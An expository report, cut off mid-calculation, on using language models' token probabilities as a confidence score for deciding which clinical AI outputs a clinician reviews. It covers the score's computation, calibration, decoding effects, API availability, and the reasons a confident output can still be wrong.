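# Token probabilities as a confidence score for sending clinical AI outputs to clinicians

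## Background: token probabilities and clinician review

A large language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time and calculates a probability for each. Researchers and hospitals use these models to suggest diagnoses, answer clinical questions, and extract facts from medical records or summarize them. Some of these systems combine the token probabilities into a confidence score between 0 and 1. Low-scoring outputs go to a clinician, and high-scoring ones go straight into use. This approach is appealing partly because it needs almost no extra computation, since the model already calculates the probabilities in order to write. However, the probabilities may not indicate whether the text is true.

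### How a language model writes

Language models write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Technische Grundlagen großer Sprachmodelle* (Blüthgen, 2025), a primer for radiologists, splits the German sentence "Kein Hinweis auf Pneumothorax" (no sign of air around the lung) into four tokens, one per word. Longer or rarer words often break into several tokens. Everything a model writes comes from its fixed vocabulary of tokens.

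Writing is a loop, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out step by step. The model takes in the input and whatever it has written so far, and gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, which can be any real number. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

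P(token *i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i*. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model scores the entire vocabulary again based on the longer text.

In an invented case, a patient has a mild fever and pain that has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, and a model is prompted for a diagnosis. The model has already written "Acute", to which it gave a probability of 0.95. For simplicity, we assume that only four tokens can come next.

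| Next token | Would lead to | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| append | appendicitis | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.63 |
| chole | cholecystitis (inflamed gallbladder) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| pancre | pancreatitis | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| divert | diverticulitis | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The software picks "append". On the next pass, the model gives "icitis" a probability of 0.99, and the diagnosis, "acute appendicitis", is complete. Its three tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.63 and 0.99. This report covers the generation-confidence score, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.84.

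If the software always picks the most probable token, the same input gives the same text every time. More often it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and then about 23 runs in 100 that reach this point would continue with "chole" and end in a different diagnosis. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a value below 1 widens the gaps between scores. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "append" rises from 0.63 to 0.86, with no new information about the patient. Blüthgen recommends low settings for factual text such as radiology reports.

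A token probability is the chance of that token given the case and the text so far. The 0.99 for "icitis" reflects spelling more than medical judgment, because few medical terms begin with "append". *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) raises the basic objection that token-based confidence captures uncertainty about the next token, and a claim can be unreliable even when every token in it was easy to predict. By contrast, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, treat the token probability as the model's internal confidence in its output. However, they worked with multiple-choice exams, where the answer is a single letter, so the probability of the token is also the probability of the answer. In free text, the two probabilities differ.

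### The routing loop

A system that routes outputs by confidence works the same way whichever confidence score it uses. The model receives a case, such as an admission note, a patient's question, or a full record, and writes an output. The software then computes a score and compares it with a threshold fixed in advance. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system accepts the output, which goes into use without anyone reviewing that case. If the score is below the threshold, the system defers the output to a clinician, who confirms or corrects it.

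Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop for emergency diagnoses in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*. Their model questioned a simulated patient, requested test results and submitted one diagnosis, which the system then accepted or deferred. Each case had four possible outcomes, since the diagnosis could be right or wrong and the system could accept or defer it. Deferring a correct diagnosis takes some clinician time, while accepting a wrong one may harm a patient. Nobody can tell accepted wrong diagnoses from accepted correct ones at the time, and researchers can count them only because they test on old cases with known answers.

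Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used a variant of this loop in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, where a model worked out which numbered course of treatment each cancer patient was on. In each round of their simulation, clinicians reviewed a fixed number of patients, starting with the least certain cases, rather than everyone below a confidence threshold. The clinicians' decisions then went into the model's prompt as precedents. The confidence score was based on how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions before, not on token probabilities.

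That is one of several possible substitutes for the token score, and two others come up often. Stated confidence is a confidence level that the model writes when asked for one. Bentegeac and colleagues told each model to rate its answer from 0 to 100. Sampling consistency is how far several independently generated answers to the same case agree in meaning. Zhang and colleagues measured it by running every case five times, which takes about five times as much computation.

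### Why not review everything, or nothing?

The cautious policy is to have a clinician check every output, but checking takes time, and how much depends on the kind of output.

Extracted facts are the quickest outputs to check individually, but there are many of them. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, human reviewers needed an average of 2.5 minutes per note to establish whether a patient had been living in a care facility, while the model needed four to six seconds. Summaries take longer to check. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports that clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a simulated primary care record before summarizing it, over 70% of a standard British appointment. A reviewer has to repeat much of that reading to verify a machine's summary properly, and *Sentence-Level Provenance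 for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* identifies searching long, repetitive notes for supporting evidence as a central barrier to adoption. *Editing with AI* (2025) concludes that doctors cannot feasibly review all answers to patients' questions if every patient asks many.

Reviewing a draft also does not reliably save time over writing from scratch. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomized trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025, with 17 physicians, six simulated eye patients and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Physicians who edited the model's drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner than those who wrote unaided, but took almost a minute longer on referral letters, and neither difference was statistically significant.

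In the same trial, expert raters scored the unedited drafts 6.0 for summaries and 5.3 for referrals on a scale from 0 to 10, the lowest scores of any group. The edited drafts scored 7.8 and 8.0. The model was small and fast even for its time, and a current one might well need less correction.

Skipping review carries a similar risk in other tasks. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model filled in research forms from radiation oncology notes, and its entries matched the reference data 83.8% of the time. Some mismatches came from errors in the reference, since about 7.5% of the routine test data did not match the values found on manual review, but a hospital that used the forms unread would still have let the model's own errors through. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports better results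 from a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025, where blinded clinicians fully trusted 85.3% of the model's summaries, partly trusted 11.6% and rejected 3.1%.

Figures like these are an argument for selective review. If most outputs are fine, a score that could find the rest would let clinicians spend their time on those. Takayama and colleagues, however, hold that clinician review should be an essential step for every document, which rules out accepting any of them unread. *Editing with AI* favors tiers of review based on the stakes of the advice. A confidence score does not measure those stakes. For example, a wrong drug dose and a wrong appointment date can both score 0.97.

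### Measuring a score on ten outputs

Suppose a model has produced ten diagnoses, a clinician has since established which were correct, and the system accepts any diagnosis scored 0.95 or higher. All the numbers are invented.

| Diagnosis | Score | Correct? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | yes | accepted |
| B | 0.98 | yes | accepted |
| C | 0.97 | yes | accepted |
| D | 0.96 | no | accepted |
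| E | 0.95 | yes | accepted |
| F | 0.94 | yes | deferred |
| G | 0.92 | no | deferred |
| H | 0.91 | yes | deferred |
| I | 0.90 | no | deferred |
| J | 0.88 | no | deferred |

Three measures describe the results at this threshold. Coverage is the share of all outputs that the system accepts, here five of ten, or 50%. Accepted accuracy is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here four of five, or 80%. Residual errors are the incorrect outputs that the system accepts, here only diagnosis D. Authors report residual errors in different ways, which can mislead a reader who compares studies. One error is 20% of the accepted outputs but 10% of all outputs. Oni and colleagues use the second kind of figure, dividing by all patients, reviewed or not.

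The clinician gets five diagnoses, two of which (F and H) were correct. Raising the threshold to 0.97 would also send D to the clinician, raising accuracy among accepted diagnoses to 100% but cutting coverage to 30%. Zhang and colleagues accepted 272 of 551 cases at their chosen threshold, and three of those were wrong, though they used sampling consistency as the score there.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones, and it does not depend on any single threshold. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of incorrect outputs accepted as the threshold changes. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect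 ranking gives 1.

With only ten outputs, we can calculate the AUROC by hand. Pairing each of the six correct diagnoses with each of the four incorrect ones gives 24 pairs. A, B and C each outscore all four incorrect diagnoses, which puts 12 pairs in the right order. E and F each outscore three, which adds 6, and H outscores two, which adds 2. The total is 20 of 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.83, so the score ranks these diagnoses well but not perfectly.

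A system is well calibrated if its scores match its observed accuracy, so that outputs scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Here the average score is 0.94, but only 60% of the diagnoses are correct. The five accepted diagnoses average 0.97 and are right 80% of the time, while the five deferred ones average 0.91 and are right 40% of the time. The scores rank the diagnoses well but are far too high in both groups. A hospital that set its threshold at 0.95, expecting 95% accuracy, would have badly overestimated the accuracy of the diagnoses it accepted.

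The two properties can come apart like this because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Raise every score in the table to the eighth power. The order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but A drops from 0.99 to 0.92 and J from 0.88 to 0.36. The top five now average 0.79 and the bottom five 0.48, much closer to the 80% and 40% that were actually correct. A threshold of 0.66 on the new scale accepts exactly the same five diagnoses as 0.95 did on the old one. (The eighth power fits because it was chosen with the answers in view. A real system would have to learn its correction on one set of cases and test it on another.)

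Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment. When they withheld the history from their simulated patient, diagnostic accuracy fell sharply. Their token-probability score still ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as before, but its values fell only a little, and for pneumonia they rose.

Conversely, a score can be well calibrated without distinguishing correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. If the system gave each of the ten diagnoses a score of 0.60, the scores would match the overall accuracy exactly, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold could separate D from A.

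## Computing the score

For an output of *k* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the generation-confidence score is

S = exp((1/*k*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

The software takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the logarithms, and raises *e* to the power of that average. Zhang and colleagues applied this formula to their emergency diagnoses and called the result ProbScore. Other authors call it length-normalized sequence probability, normalized probability or length-normalized likelihood.

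### From the whole text to one number

A language model gives probabilities to tokens, and the probability of a whole text follows from them by the chain rule. Multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(text) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

In another invented case, a model writes the diagnosis "acute cholecystitis" as three tokens, "acute", "chole" and "cystitis", with probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.98. Their product is 0.53. If the software repeatedly generated the diagnosis by drawing tokens at random from the model's probabilities, about 53 runs in 100 would produce exactly this text. The product does not require the tokens to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier tokens into account, although *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code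 Summarization* (2024) describes it as resting on an independence assumption.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the text grows. A hundred tokens at 0.99 each have a product of 0.37, so a threshold on the product would mostly send clinicians the long outputs. Taking the *k*-th root of the product, where *k* is the number of tokens, corrects for length. The result is the geometric mean, which is 0.99 for the hundred tokens and 0.81 for "acute cholecystitis".

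The formula for S does the same calculation in logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and the root into a division. The three logarithms are −0.105, −0.511 and −0.020. Their average is −0.212, and exp(−0.212) is 0.81. Using logarithms keeps a computer from rounding the product to zero when there are many tokens. A thousand tokens with a probability of 0.4 each have a product of about 10⁻³⁹⁸, which is smaller than any positive number that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can represent. The sum of their logarithms is about −916, which is well within its range.

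Once the root is taken to normalize for length, the score is no longer a probability. *MARS* (2024) notes that length-normalized scores do not form a probability distribution. For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 at every step, the four possible two-token texts each have a probability of 0.25, and these add up to 1. The geometric mean for each text is 0.5, and these add up to 2.

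Taking the root can also reverse a ranking. A one-token diagnosis with a probability of 0.80 has a higher product than a three-token diagnosis with a probability of 0.90 per token (0.80 against 0.73), but a lower S (0.80 against 0.90). An S of 0.81 therefore does not mean that the model would write this text 81% of the time, let alone that the text has an 81% chance of being correct.

### Perplexity and the origins of the score

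Anyone who has read about language models may know S in another form. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, is its reciprocal:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*k*) Σ log *p*ᵢ) = 1/S

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each step. "Acute cholecystitis" has a perplexity of 1.24. An S of 0.5 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. Accepting outputs with an S of at least 0.95 means accepting those with a perplexity of at most 1.05.

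Speech-recognition researchers at IBM introduced perplexity in the 1970s to measure how hard a recognition task was. They and later researchers mostly calculated it on human-written text. The confidence score applies the same arithmetic to the model's own output. Because models tend to generate tokens to which they assign high probability, the score is usually high.

Developers of machine translation systems began dividing the log-probability by some measure of length because the raw product favors short candidate sentences over long ones. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, then studied how to measure a model's uncertainty about whole sequences as well as single tokens, using translation and speech recognition as test cases. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) credits them with popularizing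 length normalization for uncertainty estimation, but calls it a heuristic. That seems right, because although the root makes long and short outputs comparable, probability theory gives no reason to treat it as the correct measure of confidence.

### Four ways to summarize the same tokens

The geometric mean has three obvious rivals: the product, the arithmetic mean and the minimum. The table compares them on five invented outputs.

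| Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean (S) | Arithmetic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.90, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 49 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 49 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 100 tokens at 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The product of the token probabilities is lower for texts with low-probability tokens and for longer texts, so a low score could come from either. For example, a 50-token text with one low-probability token and a 100-token text with none can both score 0.37.

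The arithmetic mean is the least sensitive of the four to a single improbable token. In a text of *k* tokens, one token can lower it by at most 1/*k*, which is 0.02 for a 50-token text. The geometric mean falls toward zero as any single token's probability does. It is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and equals it only when all the tokens have the same probability.

Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, chose the geometric mean for this reason. They extracted facts from drug labels and chest X-ray reports, where one improbable token, such as a misspelled drug name or a wrong anatomical modifier, usually means an error. *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* offers some support from outside medicine. For machine-written summaries of computer code, the geometric mean was consistently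 better calibrated than the arithmetic mean, which high token probabilities can inflate.

*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) treats the same sensitivity as a weakness, since one unusual word can lower the score of an otherwise probable answer. The effect of a single token depends on the length of the output. In a three-token diagnosis, a rare but correct term can cause an unnecessary referral to a clinician. In a 50-token text, a token with a probability of 0.60 barely changes the score, even if that token names the drug.

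The minimum token probability avoids this dilution because it depends only on the least probable token. The intuition, given in *Functional Entropy* (2026), is that a single low-confidence token may mean the whole output is unreliable. But length also affects the minimum, because a longer text is more likely to contain an improbable token for a harmless reason, such as a choice between two synonyms.

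On very short outputs the choice hardly matters. Dmitriev and Liba (2026), in *Native Association*, compared the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean and the minimum on jersey numbers that a model had read from sports images, mostly one or two tokens long, and found no material difference. With a single token, such as the letter of an exam answer, all four summaries are the same number. For longer outputs it is easy to keep more than one. The toolkit in CVS Health's *White-Box Uncertainty Quantification*, from the American pharmacy and insurance company, reports the geometric mean and the minimum by default and offers the product as an option. (Other scores weight each token by its importance to the meaning.)

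### Which tokens to score

The formula works on any run of tokens, and the choice of run often changes the score more than the choice of average does. If the three tokens of "acute cholecystitis" from the earlier example appear in a 200-token admission note whose other tokens average 0.97, the diagnosis alone scores 0.81 and the whole note scores 0.97. With a threshold of 0.95, the system would send the diagnosis to a clinician if it scored the diagnosis separately, but would accept it as part of the note. Even if each of the three diagnosis tokens had a probability of only 0.10, the note would score 0.94.

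Zhang and colleagues calculated separate scores for the final diagnosis and the model's accompanying reasoning. They averaged each score over five runs of each case, so a hospital that ran each case once would probably get noisier scores. Scoring only the final diagnosis also has a drawback, because a model that has already named a disease in its reasoning may assign a high probability to the same name at the end.

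For extracted facts, it is natural to score each field separately. Shrestha and Kim gave every extracted entity its own score, so that one report could contain both accepted and deferred entities. Most of their scores lay between 0.9 and 1, so they stretched that region with the logit function, log(S/(1 − S)), which maps 0.90 to 2.2, 0.99 to 4.6 and 0.999 to 6.9. This does not affect the AUROC, but it makes thresholds near the top of the scale easier to see and set.

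A field's score also depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose a model extracts a dose and gives the number a probability of 0.60 and the unit, "mg", a probability of 0.99. The number alone scores 0.60, but the geometric mean of the two is 0.77. Quotation marks, brackets and field names can also inflate the score, so the software has to apply one rule about which tokens count. If that rule changes, the threshold has to be chosen again.

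Some methods select the tokens that matter for the answer from a long chain of reasoning and multiply their probabilities. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) examines one such method, UQAC, and objects that its product depends on both the probabilities and the number of tokens selected. If a hard case leads to more selected tokens, the score falls even when each one was easy to predict. The score might still be useful, but a reader could not tell whether a low value came from low probabilities or from a large number of tokens. Dividing out the length, as S does, removes the direct effect of the count.

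### Probabilities before and after the decoding settings

Temperature is one of several settings that change a model's raw probabilities before the software picks a token. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling, also called top-*p*, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. After either cut, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A system can record a token's probability before or after these changes.

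The difference can be large, as the token "append" from the earlier appendicitis example shows.

| Setting | Probability of "append" after the change |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.63 |
| Only the two most probable tokens kept | 0.73 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 1.00 |

The last row matters in practice because Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01 in their main experiments, with no top-*k* or nucleus cut. If they had recorded probabilities after applying that temperature, almost every diagnosis would have scored close to 1. But more than three-quarters of the diagnoses scored below 0.98, which is hard to explain unless they recorded the probabilities before applying it.

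Raw probabilities are the better input for a confidence score. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (2024) points out that after a top-*k* or nucleus cut, the raw probabilities of the tokens still available add up to less than 1, so their product is not the true chance of producing the text. But it argues that this does little harm because the raw values still rank outputs by their probability under the model, and a confidence score mainly needs the ranking.

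Fixed output formats raise a similar problem. Hospital software often needs a diagnosis from a set list, or a record with named fields. To guarantee this, the software can block every token that would break the format and rescale the probabilities of the permitted ones. Suppose the list in the appendicitis example contains cholecystitis and pancreatitis but omits appendicitis by mistake. The model's raw probability for "chole" is 0.23. Blocking "append" and "divert" raises it to 0.73. The forced answer now looks fairly confident, although the model gave a higher probability to a diagnosis that the list did not allow. If the format permits only one token at some position, that token gets a probability of 1, regardless of its raw probability.

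Dmitriev and Liba's model had to write the team, jersey number and location of each player in a sports image in a strict format, so the probabilities recorded during writing covered only the permitted tokens. They recovered the unrestricted probabilities with a second pass. The software fed the finished text back into the model, which calculated probabilities over the full vocabulary at every position, and then read off the value for the token already there. The model wrote nothing new, so the pass took only about 150 milliseconds, a tenth of the time needed to generate the text. The same method would work for clinical forms, provided the hospital can run the model on a text of its choosing and see the probabilities.

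### Access to log-probabilities in late 2026

Many hospitals would access a model through a commercial provider's programming interface (API). They can compute S only if the API returns log-probabilities, and as of late 2026 the APIs for several of the strongest models do not.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's main interfaces, still lists a setting called logprobs, which returns the log-probability of each token in the visible message but not in hidden reasoning. The setting does not work when a model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of late November 2026, developers must remove it from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot, so neither of those two can supply the score. The September 2026 release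 note for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog* states that the model does not support log-probabilities.

A hospital that wants S from these models therefore has to turn reasoning off, which may well make the diagnoses worse on difficult cases. Going back to an older model would only be a temporary solution, because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. GPT-4.1 is one of the two models Shrestha and Kim used.

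Support for log-probabilities can also fail without warning. In spring 2026, a developer reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that requests for log-probabilities from GPT-5.2 had started failing after working a few days earlier. Other users traced the errors to requests that also asked for the probabilities of two or more alternative tokens. Requests for only the chosen tokens' probabilities still worked, and S uses only those. A clinical system would still need a rule for missing scores, and the safe rule is to defer the output.

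Whether Google provides log-probabilities depends on the interface. Dong (2025) announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in the July 2025 post *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists the log-probability of each chosen token, those of the leading alternatives, and an average called avgLogprobs. Raising *e* to the power of that average gives S for the whole response, but scoring a single field still requires the individual token values. Google's newer Interactions API leaves these options out. LossFunctionary asked about the gap on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, and was told that this was "working as intended".

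Researchers have also been unable to use token probabilities with some models. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting models to withhold unreliable answers to factual questions. One method ranked answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities. The researchers could test it on Llama 3, which has downloadable weights, but marked it "not supported" for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which they reached through APIs. For those two models, they could use only stated confidence and other methods that need just the text.

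All this favors models that a hospital runs on its own machines. Zhang and colleagues ran downloadable models on their own graphics processors with vLLM, a program for serving language models, and could score the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. A hospital that runs its own model can choose raw probabilities, add a second pass for fixed formats, and keep the same model version for as long as its threshold depends on it. Running the model locally also keeps patient records on site.

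Using a local model instead of a cloud model may reduce accuracy only slightly. On the seven-disease test that Zhang and colleagues used, the best local model, Qwen-3.5, was right in 90.0% of cases, and the cloud model GPT-5.2 was right in 90.7%. But GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and the gap between local models and the best cloud models of late 2026 could be wider, particularly on cases harder than appendicitis or a urinary tract infection.

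## Why a high score can accompany a wrong output

A high S means that the model assigned a high probability to each token, given the case and the text before it. Six mechanisms can make S an unreliable sign of correctness. Most raise the scores of wrong outputs, but one lowers the scores of correct outputs, which is just as harmful to a system that sorts outputs by score.

### Later tokens follow from earlier ones

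*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, a benchmark of 27 confidence methods, includes a case in which a model wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", poisoning by drugs that block the chemical messenger acetylcholine. The name takes five tokens: "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". The model gave "Ant" a very low probability, but the other four tokens were easy to predict once "Ant" was written, so the average probability over the five was 0.754.

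Invented token probabilities of 0.25, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90 give a similar result. Their geometric mean is 0.73, even though the token that did most to settle the diagnosis had a probability of only 0.25. The published figure appears to be an arithmetic mean, which can stay high even when one token's probability is much lower than that. For example, if the first of five tokens has a probability of 0.01 and the other four have 0.94 each, the arithmetic mean is 0.754. For a geometric mean of 0.754, the first token would need a probability of at least 0.24, even if the other four each had a probability of 1.

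If one token in a disease's name has probability *q* and the other *k* − 1 tokens each have probability 1, the score S is the *k*-th root of *q*. The same *q* therefore produces a higher score when the name has more tokens.

| Tokens in the name | S when the first token has probability 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.84 |

With a threshold of 0.80, a system would defer the one-token diagnosis and accept the eight-token one. Rare diseases and drug reactions often have long names, and these may well be the diagnoses that most need review. If all diagnoses had names of the same length, length would not change their ranking, and a hospital could set a higher threshold.

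### One bad token in a long text

Suppose a model writes a 100-token discharge summary in which 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the remaining token, a wrong dose, has a probability of 0.01. The summary's score S, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, is still 0.95. It would pass a threshold of 0.90, and so would a summary with two such wrong tokens, which scores just above 0.90.

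The score can also rank a wrong output above a correct one. A correct summary in which every token has a probability of 0.94 scores lower than the one with the wrong dose. Such a summary is quite plausible, because clinical prose offers many harmless choices of wording, such as "presented with" or "was admitted with". Over a whole text, these choices can lower the score more than a dangerous error does.

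The assumed probability of 0.01 is also unusually low, since the software would rarely pick such a token. If it always writes the most probable token, a wrong dose is more likely to have a probability of, say, 0.50, which would barely lower S.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 685,000 long answers to scientific questions in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. One method they tested combines token-level confidence into a score for the whole answer, and they list dilution by grammatical tokens among its faults. Answers to their hardest set of questions averaged 2,403 tokens. In an answer that long, a single token with probability 0.01 would lower S by only about 0.002.

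### Several correct wordings share the probability

A right answer can also score low because its probability is split among several possible wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence.

A wrong diagnosis can score higher than a correct one when the correct one has several names, because the model splits its probability among them. Suppose a case clearly points to a heart attack. The model gives a probability of 0.40 to "myocardial", which would lead to "myocardial infarction", 0.35 to "heart", and 0.20 to "acute", which would lead to "acute myocardial infarction". These add up to 0.95 for one diagnosis. But if the model writes "myocardial" and then "infarction", which has a probability of 0.99, S is only 0.63. In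 another case, the model wrongly diagnoses sepsis, which has one usual name, and gives that single token a probability of 0.75, so S is 0.75.

Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, found reading-comprehension examples in which the top answer had a low average log-probability when the model divided the probability among several correct answers. They used BART and Flan-T5, which are far smaller and older than current models, but the arithmetic is the same for any model. A single-letter exam answer avoids this problem, but a free-text summary is fully exposed to it because it can be worded in countless ways.

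### Facts left out

A discharge summary might describe a patient's pneumonia, antibiotics and follow-up appointment correctly but leave out a penicillin allergy. Every statement in it could be true and every token probable. The score averages the probabilities of only the tokens in the text, so it can be high despite the omission.

Leaving something out can raise the score. Suppose that mentioning a patient's allergy in a summary takes ten tokens with a probability of 0.70 each, because the names of drugs and reactions are hard to predict, and the other 90 tokens each have a probability of 0.99. The summary scores 0.96 with the allergy and 0.99 without it.

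Omitting an allergy from a summary might lower the score slightly. Where the model could have mentioned the allergy, it gave some probability to doing so, which left less for the token it wrote instead. But that is one token among many, and its probability may still have been quite high because the allergy could have come later in the summary. A form with a fixed allergy field partly avoids this problem because the model has to write something there, even if only "none", and the software can score that entry.

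### Missing or ignored evidence

A token probability depends on the input the model received, which may lack the facts needed to settle the case. In another example from *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, a patient reports stomach pain and fever, and the model diagnoses food poisoning. This diagnosis fits everything the patient said, but so do appendicitis and a urinary tract infection. A doctor would ask more questions, but the model can give food poisoning a high probability without asking any if it is the most familiar explanation for these symptoms.

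The same paper describes a model that repeatedly diagnoses flu from little more than a fever because flu is so common. The paper uses this case to criticize sampling consistency, but the criticism also applies to S. If the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities and the model writes "flu" in almost every run, the model must be giving "flu" a high probability. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows much the same thing. When they withheld the history, accuracy fell sharply but the scores fell only a little.

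A model can also receive evidence that has little influence on its answer. Researchers have tested this most directly with vision-language models, which take images and text as input. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models on yes-or-no questions about medical images from three benchmarks, then repeated the questions without the image, with a black image and with an unrelated medical image. The study measured confidence as the probability of whichever answer the model preferred.

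| Image | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct image | 76.2% | 0.871 |
| No image | 54.4% | 0.790 |
| Black image | 54.0% | 0.794 |
| Unrelated medical image | 56.0% | 0.901 |

Without the correct image, the models did little better than guessing, yet their confidence fell by only 0.08 with a black image and rose with an unrelated one. Their answers changed much more. The answers for the black image matched the original answers 57% of the time, compared with about half the time for two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers.

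Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, also found that images matter to the answers. Given a blank image, five general-purpose models lost 60.9% of their previously correct answers. The researchers then replaced each medical image with three unrelated photographs in turn and identified the answers that never changed. These answers were less accurate than the others, so a useful score should have been lower for them, but their mean token log-probability, which is the logarithm of S, was significantly higher. This is the most direct evidence here against S, although it comes from one benchmark, and only four of the models had enough unchanged answers to count.

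In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced chest X-rays with ones for which the correct answer was the opposite. Four systems that did use the image still repeated about half of their previously correct answers, which were now wrong. Another model answered yes regardless of the image. Confidence was no higher for correct answers that depended on the region of the X-ray showing the finding than for correct answers that did not.

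A blank image may be too easy a test for stronger models. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, and none reported a lesion on a blank image. They also edited images to replace lesions with normal-looking tissue. The models still reported the lesion in 41.1% to 61.6% of these images, compared with 9.0% to 30.9% of images that had never contained one. The study measured answers, not token probabilities, but it suggests that a model can pass the blank-image test and still base its answers on what is likely rather than what the image shows.

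Some confidence without an image is reasonable because the question often contains clues. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered 72.0% of questions correctly with the images and 54.9% with blank ones.

Other signs of confidence do not reliably reveal the problem either. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, found that stated confidence did not fall when they changed the mammogram. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested whether a model would abandon a diagnosis more readily if it had never seen the real image. When its diagnosis was doubted without a reason, the model abandoned 62.5% of diagnoses made with the image and 51.8% of those made without it. The model had pointed out the blank image in 35 of 60 cases, so its text sometimes revealed the problem even though its readiness to abandon a diagnosis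 did not.

### Further training and written reasoning

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, developers train them to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Post-training can push token probabilities toward 1.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that in a certain kind of case the correct answer is "yes" 60% of the time, and nothing in the input helps to tell the cases apart. A model gives "yes" a probability *p* and "no" a probability 1 − *p*. Pretraining penalizes it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so its average loss is

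−0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*)

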